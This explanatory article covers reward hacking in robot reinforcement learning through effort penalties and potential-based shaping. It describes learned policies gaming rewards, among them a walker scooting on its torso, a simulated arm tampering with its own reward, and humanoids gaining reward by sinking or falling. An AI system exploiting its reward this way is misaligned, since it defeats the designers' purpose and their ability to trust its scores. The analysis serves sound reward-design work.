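# Reward hacking through energy and effort penalties in robot reinforcement learning

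## What is a physical-cost penalty, and when is it being hacked?

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a formula, called the reward, that scores each moment of a machine's behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's control program by trial and error to raise the total score. Many walking robots now learn to move this way. Their rewards usually have one part that adds points for doing the job and another that subtracts points for the torque, power or abrupt motion used. The second part is a physical-cost penalty. It takes almost no computation in simulation, and it stands in for things that are awkward to measure, such as battery drain and gearbox wear. The penalty can be hacked when a robot can lower it without doing the job well, or without saving any energy.

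As an example, suppose a four-legged robot is told to walk forward at 1 m/s. *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) trained simulated robots to follow such commands, including the Unitree Go2, a commercial quadruped with 12 motors, and the numbers here come from its published settings. Fifty times a second, the robot collects what it can about its current state, within the limits of its sensors: joint angles and velocities, how fast the body is rotating, which way is down, the commanded speed, and the policy's previous output. The policy, a neural network, maps these readings to an action, which is a target angle for each joint. A spring-like controller then converts the gap between the target and actual angles into torque, so the network is penalized for torque that it doesn't set directly.

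The main term of the reward at each step is 2·exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the gap in m/s between actual and commanded velocity. If the command is 1 m/s, the robot receives 2.0 per step at that speed (before a scaling common to all terms), 1.92 at 0.9 m/s, 0.74 at 0.5 m/s, and 0.04 standing still. A second term adds up to 1.0 for turning at the commanded rate, and a robot told to walk straight ahead can receive all of that without moving.

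An attempt, called an episode, lasts at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. The algorithm is designed to increase the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. Bohlinger and Peters set γ to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts for about 61% of its full value, and one five seconds ahead for about 8%.

Training happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body and the ground push on each other. Training the single-robot models took a billion simulation steps, with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel, which is equivalent to roughly 230 days of walking. The simulator also provides the torque and velocity at every joint, so effort penalties are easy to add. But the policy also learns from the simulator's errors, which show up only at sim-to-real transfer, when the trained policy runs on a physical machine.

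### What the formulas charge for

The simplest form of the reward is r = r_task − λc, where c is the physical cost and λ is the penalty weight. In the formulas below, τ is the torque at a joint, q̇ is the joint's velocity, q̈ is its acceleration and a is the action. Each sum runs over the joints, and the sums for the three kinds of work also run over time.

- Squared torque, Σ τ², stands for heat in the motor windings. Current grows with torque, and heat grows with the square of current.
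- Absolute torque, Σ |τ|, stands for effort in general. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) uses it as its main definition of energy.
- Signed work, Σ τq̇, is the net mechanical energy the motors put into the body.
- Absolute work, Σ |τq̇|, counts energy put in and energy absorbed alike, as if braking cost as much as pushing.
- Positive work, Σ max(τq̇, 0), counts only the energy put in and lets the robot brake for free.
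- Joint acceleration, Σ q̈², stands for shaking and impact, and through them for wear.
- Action rate, Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)², stands for sudden changes of command that a real motor follows badly or not at all.

A knee that puts 40 J into a push-off and absorbs 30 J on landing does 10 J of signed work, 70 J of absolute work and 40 J of positive work. When it holds a crouch without moving, all three are zero, but the motor still draws current and the squared-torque term still penalizes the effort.

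None of the seven quantities is the energy drawn from the battery, and designers disagree about which to use. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) penalises only positive work, on the grounds that legs need to absorb energy to stay stable from step to step, and an absolute-power term would penalise that absorption as heavily as active pushing. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses absolute power and turns the penalty into a bonus that shrinks as power rises.

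A current reward function contains many such terms. The table that Bohlinger and Peters published in 2026 has 23: two for tracking the command, two small rewards for staying up, and 19 penalties. Six penalties directly target effort or abruptness (joint velocity, joint acceleration, squared torque, positive power, action rate, and a second-difference version of action rate that penalizes jerky commands). The rest deal with posture, joint limits, foot contacts and collisions. The weights alone do not show which terms matter, because the units differ. Squared torque, a proxy for heat, and positive power, a proxy for work, both have a weight of 0.0004. If each joint bore 20 N·m and put out 40 W, the torque penalty would be 0.16 per step, ten times the power penalty of 0.016.

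Reward functions with about 20 terms are not unusual. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) lists 18 terms, 16 of them penalties. *MPC-Injection* (Xing, Ree and Plancher, 2026) uses as a baseline a hand-tuned reward with 21 terms, 13 of them penalties. None of the 13 penalizes torque or power, and the only effort penalties are on joint acceleration and action rate.

### Three reasons to charge for effort

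Sometimes the owner adds a penalty because they want the robot to use less energy. *Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Lunar Gravity* (2025) builds its penalty from drivetrain losses. These are the heat in the windings, computed from the gearbox ratio, torque constant and resistance, and any braking energy that doesn't return to the battery. The electronics of the robot, Magnecko, cannot return any, so the model sets recovery to zero. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) fits separate power curves to a robot's wheels and propellers, because a penalty on command size would treat equally large commands alike even though the two draw very different power. The paper acknowledges that this term models propulsion energy and does not measure total battery use. A penalty of this kind succeeds if the robot does the same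 job at the same speed with lower measured energy use.

More often the penalty is a regulariser, a term that keeps the learned motion within what the hardware can handle. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) divides its reward into task, regulation and style terms. The regulation terms are meant to smooth actions and prevent drastic motion, excess torque and over-extended joints. *CLF-RL* (2025) has three such terms, for squared control, action rate and joint limits. A regulariser succeeds if the robot runs without shaking itself apart or hitting its motors' limits, even if it uses more energy.

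The weights on such terms vary widely. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) lists squared-torque weights of 0.00001 for the ANYmal quadrupeds, 0.0002 for three smaller Unitree quadrupeds and 0.00000015 for the leg joints of the Unitree G1 humanoid. Part of this spread comes from robot size, because larger robots use larger torques and squaring magnifies the difference, but the weights still can't be read as a penalty per joule.

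A penalty can also be a hint that helps the learner find a good gait sooner. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance* tilts gravity in the simulator during early training, so that it helps pull the robot forward, as it would on a downhill slope. The positive-work penalty then discourages the policy from replacing this assistance with motor power. Any ordinary effort regulariser stays in the base reward as a separate term. A hint succeeds if, after less training, the finished policy does the task at least as well as it would have without the hint. However, adding a term to the reward generally changes which policy is best, unless the term has the form known as potential-based shaping.

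One formula can serve all of these purposes, and papers do not always keep them apart. In *Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy For Whole-body Manipulation and Locomotion Skills* (2025), the torque penalty is meant to minimise energy consumption, but it is grouped with regularisation terms whose stated purpose is smooth, stable motion. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) separates the purposes better. It labels its torque and acceleration terms "effort" penalties and reports cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance, as a separate result. A penalty's purpose must be clear before it can be called hacked. For example, a torque penalty added to protect the gearboxes has not been hacked if it protects them but does not extend battery life.

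### Three outcomes that get called hacking

If the earlier robot, told to walk at 1 m/s, settles at 0.9 m/s, it loses 0.08 of tracking reward per step. If the slower gait lowers its penalties by more than that, 0.9 m/s is the better choice under this reward. The designer intended this trade-off, or at least accepted it by choosing λ, and can change λ if they dislike the result.

Trade-offs can be hard to recognise from a headline number. In *PhySA* (2026), a method for smoother humanoid walking cut mechanical power per step by 43% against its baseline over eight paired trials. Torque rose by 6%, so the whole saving came from joints moving 35% more slowly. Work per episode fell by only 13%, over episodes that ran 57% longer. This is probably a good result if the goal was gentler motion. If the goal was the same walk for less energy, we would also need to know the distance covered, which neither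 power nor work measures.

A different failure occurs when another policy would score higher under the same reward but the learner never finds it. Xing and colleagues give a clear example, although it doesn't involve effort. They rewarded a simulated Go2 for completing a barrel roll, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed. They then mixed in data from a conventional controller until it made up a quarter of the learner's stored experience. The robot rolled with the reward unchanged, so the earlier failure was in the search. Engineers say such a search is stuck in a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score, though a large change would raise it.

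The robot in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) probably belongs here too. When trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams, it tends to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling, and it never gets across with the exponential tracking reward alone. The designers added a bonus for keeping forward speed within a band around the command. Because the bonus changed the reward, it does not quite prove that crossing already scored higher under the original one. Halting may have scored higher if the risk of falling was high enough.

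A policy can score as well as any other and still be useless. Xing and colleagues rewarded a simulated two-legged walker only for the speed of its torso, and it learned to scoot, dragging the top of its torso along the ground. With controller data mixed in, it learned to walk upright, for a similar return. A Go2 trained on a comparably simple reward vibrated its legs, with a return close to that of a proper trot. The paper calls these behaviours locally optimal, but that seems to understate the flaw in the reward. When scooting and walking earn about the same, the reward gives even a perfect search no basis for choosing walking. Sabatini and colleagues noticed a milder version with the G1 humanoid, which did not always move naturally when its final reward was high.

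Only this last outcome is reward hacking in the strict sense of raising the reward as written while failing its purpose. On video the three can look identical. A robot standing still may be responding correctly to a very large λ, may be stuck, or may have found that standing still earns the most reward. One can tell them apart by taking a policy that does the job properly and scoring it under the same reward. If it scores higher than the learned policy, the search failed. If it scores the same or lower, more training will not help, and the remaining question is whether the designer wanted the robot to stand still.

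Neither of Xing's two useless gaits came from an effort penalty, because neither reward had one. Designers add penalties partly to rule out this kind of twitching and scraping, so a term that closes one loophole can open another. *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026), on a quadcopter that hops on one leg, claims that penalising "true electro-mechanical waste" and tracking a target energy "eradicates" reward hacking. That is hard to accept as a general claim, because an effort penalty did not prevent reward hacking in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026). There, a simulated arm was rewarded for reaching a target and penalised for large, energy-intensive actions. The experimenters added a region where the arm could tamper with its own reward, and a standard algorithm consistently discovered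 how to do so once a target happened to fall inside that region.

People sometimes describe a hacked energy term by saying that the robot reduced its energy penalty "without learning the underlying physics". This is quite precise as a claim about behaviour, though close to untestable as a claim about what a neural network understands. It means that the policy saves energy only under its training conditions and only by the measure used in training. A policy can have either problem without the other. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization* points out that mechanical power can understate the current drawn from the battery when torque is high and motion is low, so a policy that braces instead of moving could score well on that measure and still drain the battery. Behaviour can also change with conditions. Xing and colleagues trained one policy to imitate their controller's motion, and it trotted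 much as the controller did in simulation but shuffled its feet along the ground on the physical Go2.

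## What movement does minimising effort produce when the task must be done?

Engineers penalised effort in machine control long before robots learned by trial and error. They used optimal control, a branch of mathematics that looks for the way to steer a system to a required result with the smallest total penalty. The dynamics equation, ẋ = f(x, u), describes how the state x (such as positions and velocities) changes under a control u, such as a force. The integral J = ∫ L(x, u) dt adds up the penalty rate L from the start until a final time T. An end condition, such as x(T) = d, fixes where the system has to finish. The solution is the control that meets the end condition with the smallest J.

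The running penalty usually includes effort, because the solutions are harsh without it. If the objective penalises only time, and a motor can push a 1 kg mass with up to 1 N in either direction, the best way to move the mass 1 m and stop it is to push forwards at 1 N for one second and then backwards at 1 N for another. Engineers call this "bang-bang" control, since the motor is always at one limit or the other. It wears out gears and leaves no spare force for correcting errors. Adding squared force to the objective penalises hard pushes disproportionately, so the best control becomes smoother. *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, treats this same mass under both a minimum-time and a quadratic objective. For systems this simple, a solver can reliably find the global optimum.

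Minimising an effort penalty alone has a trivial solution, which is to do nothing. The end condition rules this out by requiring, for example, that the mass be a metre away at time T. The usual reinforcement-learning reward has no end condition. The task is one more term in a sum, so a policy can give up some task reward whenever the other terms improve by more.

### A pushed mass

Take a 1 kg mass at rest on a frictionless surface. A motor pushes it for T seconds, and its final speed doesn't matter. An early push moves it further than a late one, because the added speed has longer to act. The distance covered is

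X = ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) u(t) dt.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this integral is at most ∫(T − t)² dt times ∫u² dt. The first of those factors is T³/3, so

∫u² dt ≥ 3X²/T³.

The push that takes the least effort, u = 3X(T − t)/T³, reaches this bound exactly. The force starts at its maximum and falls in a straight line to zero. To cover 1 m in 1 s, it starts at 3 N and the total effort is 3. A constant 2 N push covers the same distance in the same time with a total effort of 4. Halving the time multiplies the minimum effort by eight.

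Now drop the end condition and reward the mass for getting close to a target d, with a score of −(X − d)² − λ∫u² dt. For any distance X the cheapest push costs 3X²/T³, so only X remains to be chosen. Setting the derivative to zero gives

X = d / (1 + 3λ/T³).

With λ = 0.1 and T = 1, the best policy covers 77% of the distance. For a target 1 m away, it scores −0.23, compared with −0.30 for going the whole way and −1 for staying put. A better learning algorithm would only find this policy more reliably. With the same λ, the best policy covers 96% of the distance if the motor has two seconds and 29% if it has half a second.

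The mass stops short because the squared error is flat at its minimum, so a small shortfall barely reduces the task reward. Stopping one centimetre short lowers the task reward by 0.0001 but lowers the effort penalty by about 0.006. The exponential velocity reward that Bohlinger and Peters used is also flat at its peak. With any such smooth reward, every positive λ leaves some of the task undone, as long as doing slightly less reduces effort. A small λ makes the shortfall negligible but never zero. At λ = 0.003, for example, the mass covers 99% of the distance.

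If the task term is instead −|X − d|, which has a corner at the target, each centimetre of shortfall reduces the task term by the same amount. For the 1 m target with λ = 0.1 and T = 1, stopping slightly short reduces the effort penalty by only 0.6 times the task reward lost, so the mass goes all the way to the target. It stops short once λ exceeds about 0.17.

Soft targets also appear outside reinforcement learning. *The Hull Problem*, an exercise in the documentation for the optimisation library OpenMDAO, concerns a sliding block whose velocity is the control. The cost is 2.5 times the squared final distance from the target, plus half the integral of the squared control over one second. The best control, worked out by hand, leaves the block a sixth of its starting distance from the target.

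The best movement also depends on how effort is measured. Suppose the penalty is on positive work instead of squared force, and the mass again has to cover 1 m in 1 s. The ideal is now a sharp shove up to 1 m/s followed by coasting, which takes 0.5 J. The tapered push that minimised squared force takes 1.1 J. Penalising work therefore favours the abrupt forces that a squared-force penalty prevents, because an instantaneous shove has unlimited squared force.

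### Gaits from minimised work

In *Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running*, Srinivasan and Ruina (2006) tested the old conjecture that people walk and run because those gaits use the least energy. Their model has a single point for a body and two massless legs that lengthen and shorten like telescopes. At most one foot touches the ground at a time, and every step repeats the one before. The optimiser could choose any pattern of leg force over time, which allows infinitely many gaits. It minimised positive work divided by weight and distance.

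Without further constraints, minimising effort gives useless solutions. Effort approaches zero if the legs grow without limit, because the walker then rolls like a spoked wheel. It also approaches zero if the steps become tiny, since swinging a massless leg takes no effort, or if the walker stands on one leg forever in the middle of a step. Srinivasan and Ruina therefore fixed the maximum leg length, the step length and the average speed.

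Under those conditions, every optimisation settled on one of three gaits. At low speeds the body vaulted over a straight leg, as in human walking. At high speeds it bounced between periods of free flight, as in running. At intermediate speeds it combined the two, a gait that people seem to use little. A smooth, level glide never took the least work. In all three optimal gaits the work comes in brief impulses between phases that need none, much like the shove and coast of the pushed mass. The model's boundary between walking and running is close to the speed and step length at which people actually switch. The model leaves out tendons and the energy needed to swing a leg, so it can't show that energy explains human gait in full. But minimising work at a fixed speed is enough to produce recognisable walking and running, without anyone specifying either.

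In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), Fu, Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on the Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped. Their reward penalised speed error and signed mechanical power, with small penalties for drifting and turning and a bonus for staying up. They trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds. At 0.375 m/s the robot walked, setting down its feet one at a time. At 0.9 m/s it trotted, moving diagonal pairs of legs together. At 1.5 m/s it bounced, with all four feet landing nearly together and about half of each cycle spent in the air. The same footfall patterns appeared on the physical robot.

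Fu and colleagues then removed the energy term. Every policy made the robot tap its feet at high frequency, which wastes energy, can burn out joint motors and does not transfer to hardware. One robot fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. These failures are probably the best argument for an effort penalty. The task reward depends on speed regardless of how the legs produce it, so something else has to penalise the bad ways of producing it.

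The energy term also didn't visibly slow the robot down. In simulation the three policies moved at 0.353, 0.970 and 1.439 m/s, two a little under target and one over. The speed penalty was proportional to the absolute error, so even close to the target it grew by 20 points per step for each 1 m/s of shortfall. Going by the published energy figures (read as joules per metre), slowing from the bounce to the trot would reduce the energy penalty by only about 8 points for each 1 m/s given up, so falling short of the target would lower the total reward.

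The title of the 2021 paper slightly overstates the role of energy. When Fu and colleagues kept the energy term but trained on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits, so gently uneven terrain was also needed. A single policy trained on all speeds at once learned only to walk and trot, until they started it off with demonstrations from the three single-speed policies.

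Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, trained one policy that switches by itself from a four-beat walk at 0.5 m/s to a trot at 2 m/s. They had to lower the energy weight as the commanded speed rose. When the weight was too large, the robot tended not to move, and the largest weight that still allowed accurate speed tracking fell steadily as speed increased. The same is true of the pushed mass. Its shortfall depends on λ/T³, so a faster task needs a smaller λ for the same fraction of it to be completed.

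Later measurements also show that the most energy-efficient gait depends on speed. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares policies that each use one fixed gait. Trotting had the lowest cost of transport at 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, and pronking, in which all four legs push off together, had the lowest at 1.5 and 2.0 m/s.

A learner with an energy penalty will not necessarily find these switches. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a Go2 on rough ground with no reward terms for gait, repeating the training 12 times with different random seeds. The robot bounded without an energy term but trotted with a penalty on absolute power, which cut its cost of transport on flat ground by 76%, from 1.18 to 0.28. The penalty also made it somewhat less capable on difficult terrain. The robot trotted at every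 commanded speed, never changing to a walk when moving slowly. Kordos and colleagues suspect this may be because their penalty is applied per unit of time rather than distance. They also found that the penalty failed without limits on the joints: the policy exploited errors in the simulator and used more energy per metre than the one trained with no penalty. There is strong evidence that an effort term removes gross waste, but the evidence that it will pick the right gait for each speed is more mixed.

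### Borrowing a slope from passive walkers

Simple legged mechanisms can walk down a shallow slope without motors because gravity replaces the energy lost at each footfall. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, from September 2026, uses this effect to help train a 33 kg Unitree G1 with 29 motors. The simulated floor stays flat while gravity tilts forwards by 5°, equivalent to a steady forward pull of about 28.5 N. In the main experiment, on forward walking, the full tilt lasts for the first 28% of training and then fades to zero over the next 28%. The remaining 44% uses normal gravity and an ordinary reward.

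Two extra reward terms fade out on the same schedule. One gives a fixed reward whenever the robot moves forwards at between 0.05 and 1.0 m/s. The other penalises positive work at the joints but not braking, because the torso and legs both have to absorb some energy to stay steady. Tilted gravity also adds 28.5 J to the robot for every metre it walks, which it has to lose through impacts or braking joints to keep a steady speed. A penalty on the absolute value of work would penalise the robot for using its joints to remove energy that gravity had supplied.

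The researchers compared five versions of the training, each with five seeds. The table gives each version's average cost of transport after training, under normal gravity, at four commanded speeds (in metres per second).

| Training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.579 |
| With speed band | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.486 | 0.558 |
| With speed band and work penalty | 0.426 | 0.422 | 0.455 | 0.510 |
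| With tilt and speed band | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| With tilt, speed band and work penalty | 0.416 | 0.405 | 0.436 | 0.491 |

The full method lowered the cost of transport by 6.8% at the slowest speed and 15.2% at the fastest, with no significant change in how well the robot kept to its commanded speed. As the researchers intended, the saving came from a reduction in positive work, which fell by 13.3% per metre at 1.0 m/s, while the energy the joints absorbed hardly changed.

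The speed band was essential. When the researchers used the tilt and the work penalty without it, the robot either moved on one leg, far from the commanded speed, or walked much less efficiently. Srinivasan and Ruina's walker, which stands on one leg forever, is a similar but more extreme case. In both cases, the work penalty had to be combined with a separate requirement to keep moving.

The tilt helped only in moderation. At 8°, one of three training runs failed, and average work per metre was 37% higher than at 5°. In another comparison, without the work penalty, leaving a 5° tilt on throughout training doubled the cost of transport at 2.0 m/s. The tilt also did not make the robot start stepping sooner. Policies trained with the speed band were stepping steadily after 1,700 to 2,600 training updates, with or without a tilt, while those trained with the ordinary reward took about 7,000.

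The gains were less even on the physical robot. The researchers deployed a version trained to walk in all directions, with and without a motion prior. The prior is an added reward for moving like the people in 127 recorded walking clips. Without it, the guidance lowered the cost of transport by 4.5% for forward walking, which is within the spread between trials. The guidance made almost no difference to the cost of sideways walking and slightly raised the cost of backward walking. With the prior, the cost fell by 16.3% forwards and 17.0% sideways, and did not change backwards. Each result comes from a single trained policy and two to six walks, so it is weak evidence of what another training run would give.

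The weak result without the prior is unsurprising, because the all-direction version saved only about 3.75% at matched speeds in simulation, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three seeds. The savings of 6.8 to 15.2% came from the forward-only version, which the researchers did not test on hardware.

### Do effort penalties shape walking "only indirectly"?

The case for tilting gravity starts from the claim that effort penalties guide the step-to-step mechanics of walking "only indirectly". This is literally true, because a sum of joint power doesn't specify when to push off or which joint should do it. The joint measurements from the all-direction version also lend the claim some support. Of the positive work the hips, knees and ankles did in swinging the legs forwards and back, the ankles contributed 5.4% under the ordinary reward and 5.1% with the guidance, which included a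 work penalty. Adding the motion prior raised the ankles' share to about 11%, compared with 40 to 50% in people. So the guidance made walking take less effort but barely changed how the joints divided the work.

Indirect guidance can still be powerful. Srinivasan and Ruina's optimiser arrived at walking and running from only a work cost and some fixed conditions, and an energy penalty changed Kordos's robot from bounding to trotting. In the table above, the speed band and the work penalty, both ordinary reward terms, together achieved between 61% and 78% of the full saving on flat ground under normal gravity, depending on speed. The tilt lowered the cost of transport by a further 2 to 4%, but the reported significance tests don't test that step because they compare each version with the baseline.

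The baseline's effort penalty was also weak, and a penalty that small may fail to shape a gait simply because of its size. The penalty on absolute power had a weight of 0.00002, while the added penalty on positive work had a weight 25 times larger. *ECO* (2026), on humanoid walking, reports that energy penalties often act only as regularisers, to avoid disrupting the main task, and so do little to reduce excess torque.

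The G1 researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of their penalty's sign from the effect of its size, and that training the same robot with an equally strong penalty on absolute power would do so. Until someone runs that comparison, their results are better evidence against tiny effort penalties than against effort penalties in general.

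## When does an energy term leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The effort penalties described so far all change which behaviour scores best, if only slightly. With any positive λ and a smooth reward, the pushed mass stopped short. A designer who wants an energy term to guide learning without changing the best behaviour needs a different kind of term. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described one. A year earlier, Randløv and Alstrøm had shown why it was needed. They trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and added a reward for progress, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward on every lap.

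The remedy is to take back on the way out whatever the learner earned on the way in. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each time the robot moves from s to s′, the learner receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. This is potential-based shaping, and under a few conditions it leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was.

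The proof only requires adding up the extra rewards. Over T steps, with the usual discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The sum telescopes, meaning that γΦ(s₁) and every later term except the last appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. This leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero, so the shaped return equals the old return minus Φ(s₀). The robot is in s₀ before it acts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their order stays the same.

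Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other form of added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged under every possible set of dynamics. Another term may still be harmless on a particular robot, but someone has to show it for that robot.

The theorem also implies that two gaits with the same return before shaping have the same return afterwards, even if one uses twice the energy. A potential can help a learner find a good gait sooner, but it can't rank the gait that uses less energy above the other. An owner who wants a lower electricity bill needs a term that changes the best policy.

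### What breaks without each condition

The potential must depend only on the state. If it also depends on the action, the leftover term is −Φ(s₀, a₀), and the learner can raise its return by choosing a first action with a low potential. The same is true at every later state.

The discount factor in the shaping term must match the learner's, and for energy penalties this is probably the condition that matters most. If the designer leaves γ out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the learner still discounts, the sum no longer collapses to −Φ(s₀). It also includes a reward of (1 − γ)Φ for every state the robot visits, so the robot is better off staying where the potential is high.

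The potential must be bounded, or the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) might not shrink. With γ = 0.99, if a policy raised the potential by 2% a step, this term would grow by about 1% a step without limit. A physical robot can't store unlimited energy, so this mainly matters in a simulation that has become unstable.

Finally, the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. The telescoping sum adds each state's potential on one step and subtracts it on the next, but the final state has no next step. If its potential isn't zero, γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the return and rewards the robot for ending in a high-potential state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) applies the same rule when training cuts an episode off at a time limit. This is correct if the learner treats the cut-off as a real ending. Many learners instead add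 an estimate of the reward still to come, as if the episode had continued. That estimate already contains −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover term, so the potential should not be set to zero in that case.

### The value function as the ideal potential

Let V(s) be the highest expected return achievable from state s. If the designer could set Φ = V, the total reward for a step would be r + γV(s′) − V(s). On average this is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the learner could recognise mistakes from the immediate reward without looking ahead. But finding V means solving the original problem, so in practice the potential is a guess at V.

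Even a perfect guess doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used the exact V as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, where the learner had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. It learned quickly when its initial value estimates were all zero, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had still not converged after 100,000 steps. The initial estimates matter because shaping is itself a way of setting them. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a learner that keeps its estimates in a table and receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose estimates started at Φ. The equivalence is exact only if the learner also chooses actions by comparing their estimates. It isn't exact for neural networks, though one would expect something similar.

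The obvious energy potential is Φ = −E, where E is the robot's kinetic energy plus its gravitational potential energy. As a guess at each state's prospects, it ranks a robot lying motionless on the floor highest. That may be reasonable for a task like calming a skidding vehicle. For walking, the ranking is wrong, because an upright robot already moving at the commanded speed has more energy than a fallen one and much better prospects. The theorem guarantees that such a guess can't change the best policy, but it can slow down the search for it.

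### Splitting work into a potential and a loss

The signed work done by the motors has a simple relation to E. Over one time step, if nothing else pushes the robot,

W = E(s′) − E(s) + D.

Work done by the motors either changes the robot's mechanical energy or is lost to friction and impacts, and D is that loss. E includes the energy of the whole body, so lifting a leg counts as well as speeding up the torso. This balance can fail in a simulator because simulated contacts sometimes add energy that no motor supplied.

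Now suppose that the designer penalises signed work with weight λ, and that there is no discounting. With Φ = −λE, the penalty on each step is

−λW = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − λD.

The first part is a potential difference, so its total over an episode depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. The second part penalizes energy losses. In steady walking, the body returns to nearly the same energy after each stride, so almost all of the penalty comes from friction and impacts. This helps explain why the signed-power penalty that Fu and colleagues used in 2021 discouraged wasteful foot-tapping. That penalty does change the best behaviour, but mostly in the ways the designers intended.

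Signed work does have a blind spot. It treats energy that the motors absorb while braking as if they had recovered it, and D doesn't include whatever they then turn into heat. The other two measures of work give no credit for braking. If N is the energy the joints absorb, then

positive work = E(s′) − E(s) + D + N

absolute work = E(s′) − E(s) + D + 2N.

The knee in the first section, with 10 J of signed work and 30 J absorbed, does 40 J of positive work and 70 J of absolute work. Absolute work equals signed work plus twice the braking energy. Because braking energy depends on how the robot moved, absolute work is not just a potential difference plus a penalty on losses. For example, a frictionless arm that lifts a 1 kg weight by 10 cm and lowers it again returns to its starting state having done zero signed work but about 2 J of absolute work.

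Squared torque is even less related to stored energy. When a robot holds a crouch, its state doesn't change, so any undiscounted potential difference is zero at every step. The squared-torque penalty still accumulates, so no choice of potential can reproduce it.

### How discounting charges rent on stored energy

Training nearly always uses a discount factor below 1, and then even the harmless part of signed work stops being harmless. The penalty contains E(s′) − E(s), but neutral shaping would need γE(s′) − E(s). This is the mismatched discount again. Over a long episode, the discounted energy changes add up to

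−E(s₀) + (1 − γ)[E(s₁) + γE(s₂) + γ²E(s₃) + …].

The robot therefore receives a penalty on every step equal to a fraction 1 − γ of the energy it holds, even if it wastes none.

A 33 kg humanoid, the weight of the Unitree G1, releases 33 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 194 J when it lowers its centre of mass by 0.6 m. With γ = 0.99, staying upright is penalised like an extra 1.94 J of work per step compared with staying down. At 50 steps a second that is equivalent to a steady 97 W, even if the joints lock and the robot uses no power. The robot can also gain reward by sitting down and getting up again. If it sinks under motor control, the braking joints do −194 J of work and the penalty becomes a bonus of 194λ. Standing up five seconds later takes the same 194 J, but discounting shrinks the penalty to about 16λ. Ignoring losses and the time the movements take, the robot gains 178λ overall, although it did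 no net work.

A robot that falls does not earn this bonus, because the ground absorbs the 194 J and the motors do no work, so the penalty is zero. A penalty on positive work alone gives no bonus either, since it ignores braking.

The penalty on stored energy may still be too small to matter. Fu and colleagues' 12 kg quadruped walked despite it. Sinking by 0.2 m would have released only about 24 J, and other reward terms favoured moving and staying up. The incentive to sink grows with the robot's weight and height, with λ, and with how heavily the learner discounts future rewards. A designer can remove it by adding λ(1 − γ)E(s′) back to the reward at each step, which turns the stored-energy part into a potential-based shaping term and leaves only the penalty on energy losses.

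### Falling as a way to cash in

An explicit shaping term with Φ = −E has the correct discount, so it adds no ongoing penalty for holding energy. But if the designer forgets to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, the return includes an extra −γᵀE(s_T), so a robot that finishes with less energy gets a higher return.

If a task ends when the 33 kg humanoid crosses a line, the leftover is 194 J worse when the robot arrives upright than when it arrives flat on the floor, before discounting and before applying the designer's chosen weight. After one second, or 50 steps, discounting reduces the difference to about 117 J, but the robot still gets more reward for diving over the line.

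The height from which the designer measures potential energy should be irrelevant, but it determines whether the robot also gains by falling early in a task where it could have kept going. If the standing pose counts as zero, the fallen pose has an energy of −194 J and a potential of +194. A fall that ends the episode after half a second then adds about 151 to the return, while standing forever adds nothing. If the fallen pose counts as zero instead, its potential is zero, as the rule requires, and the error happens to disappear. If the designer measures from the floor and the fallen robot's centre of mass is 10 cm up, its energy is 32 J. Ending the episode then carries a small penalty, which biases the robot slightly against stopping.

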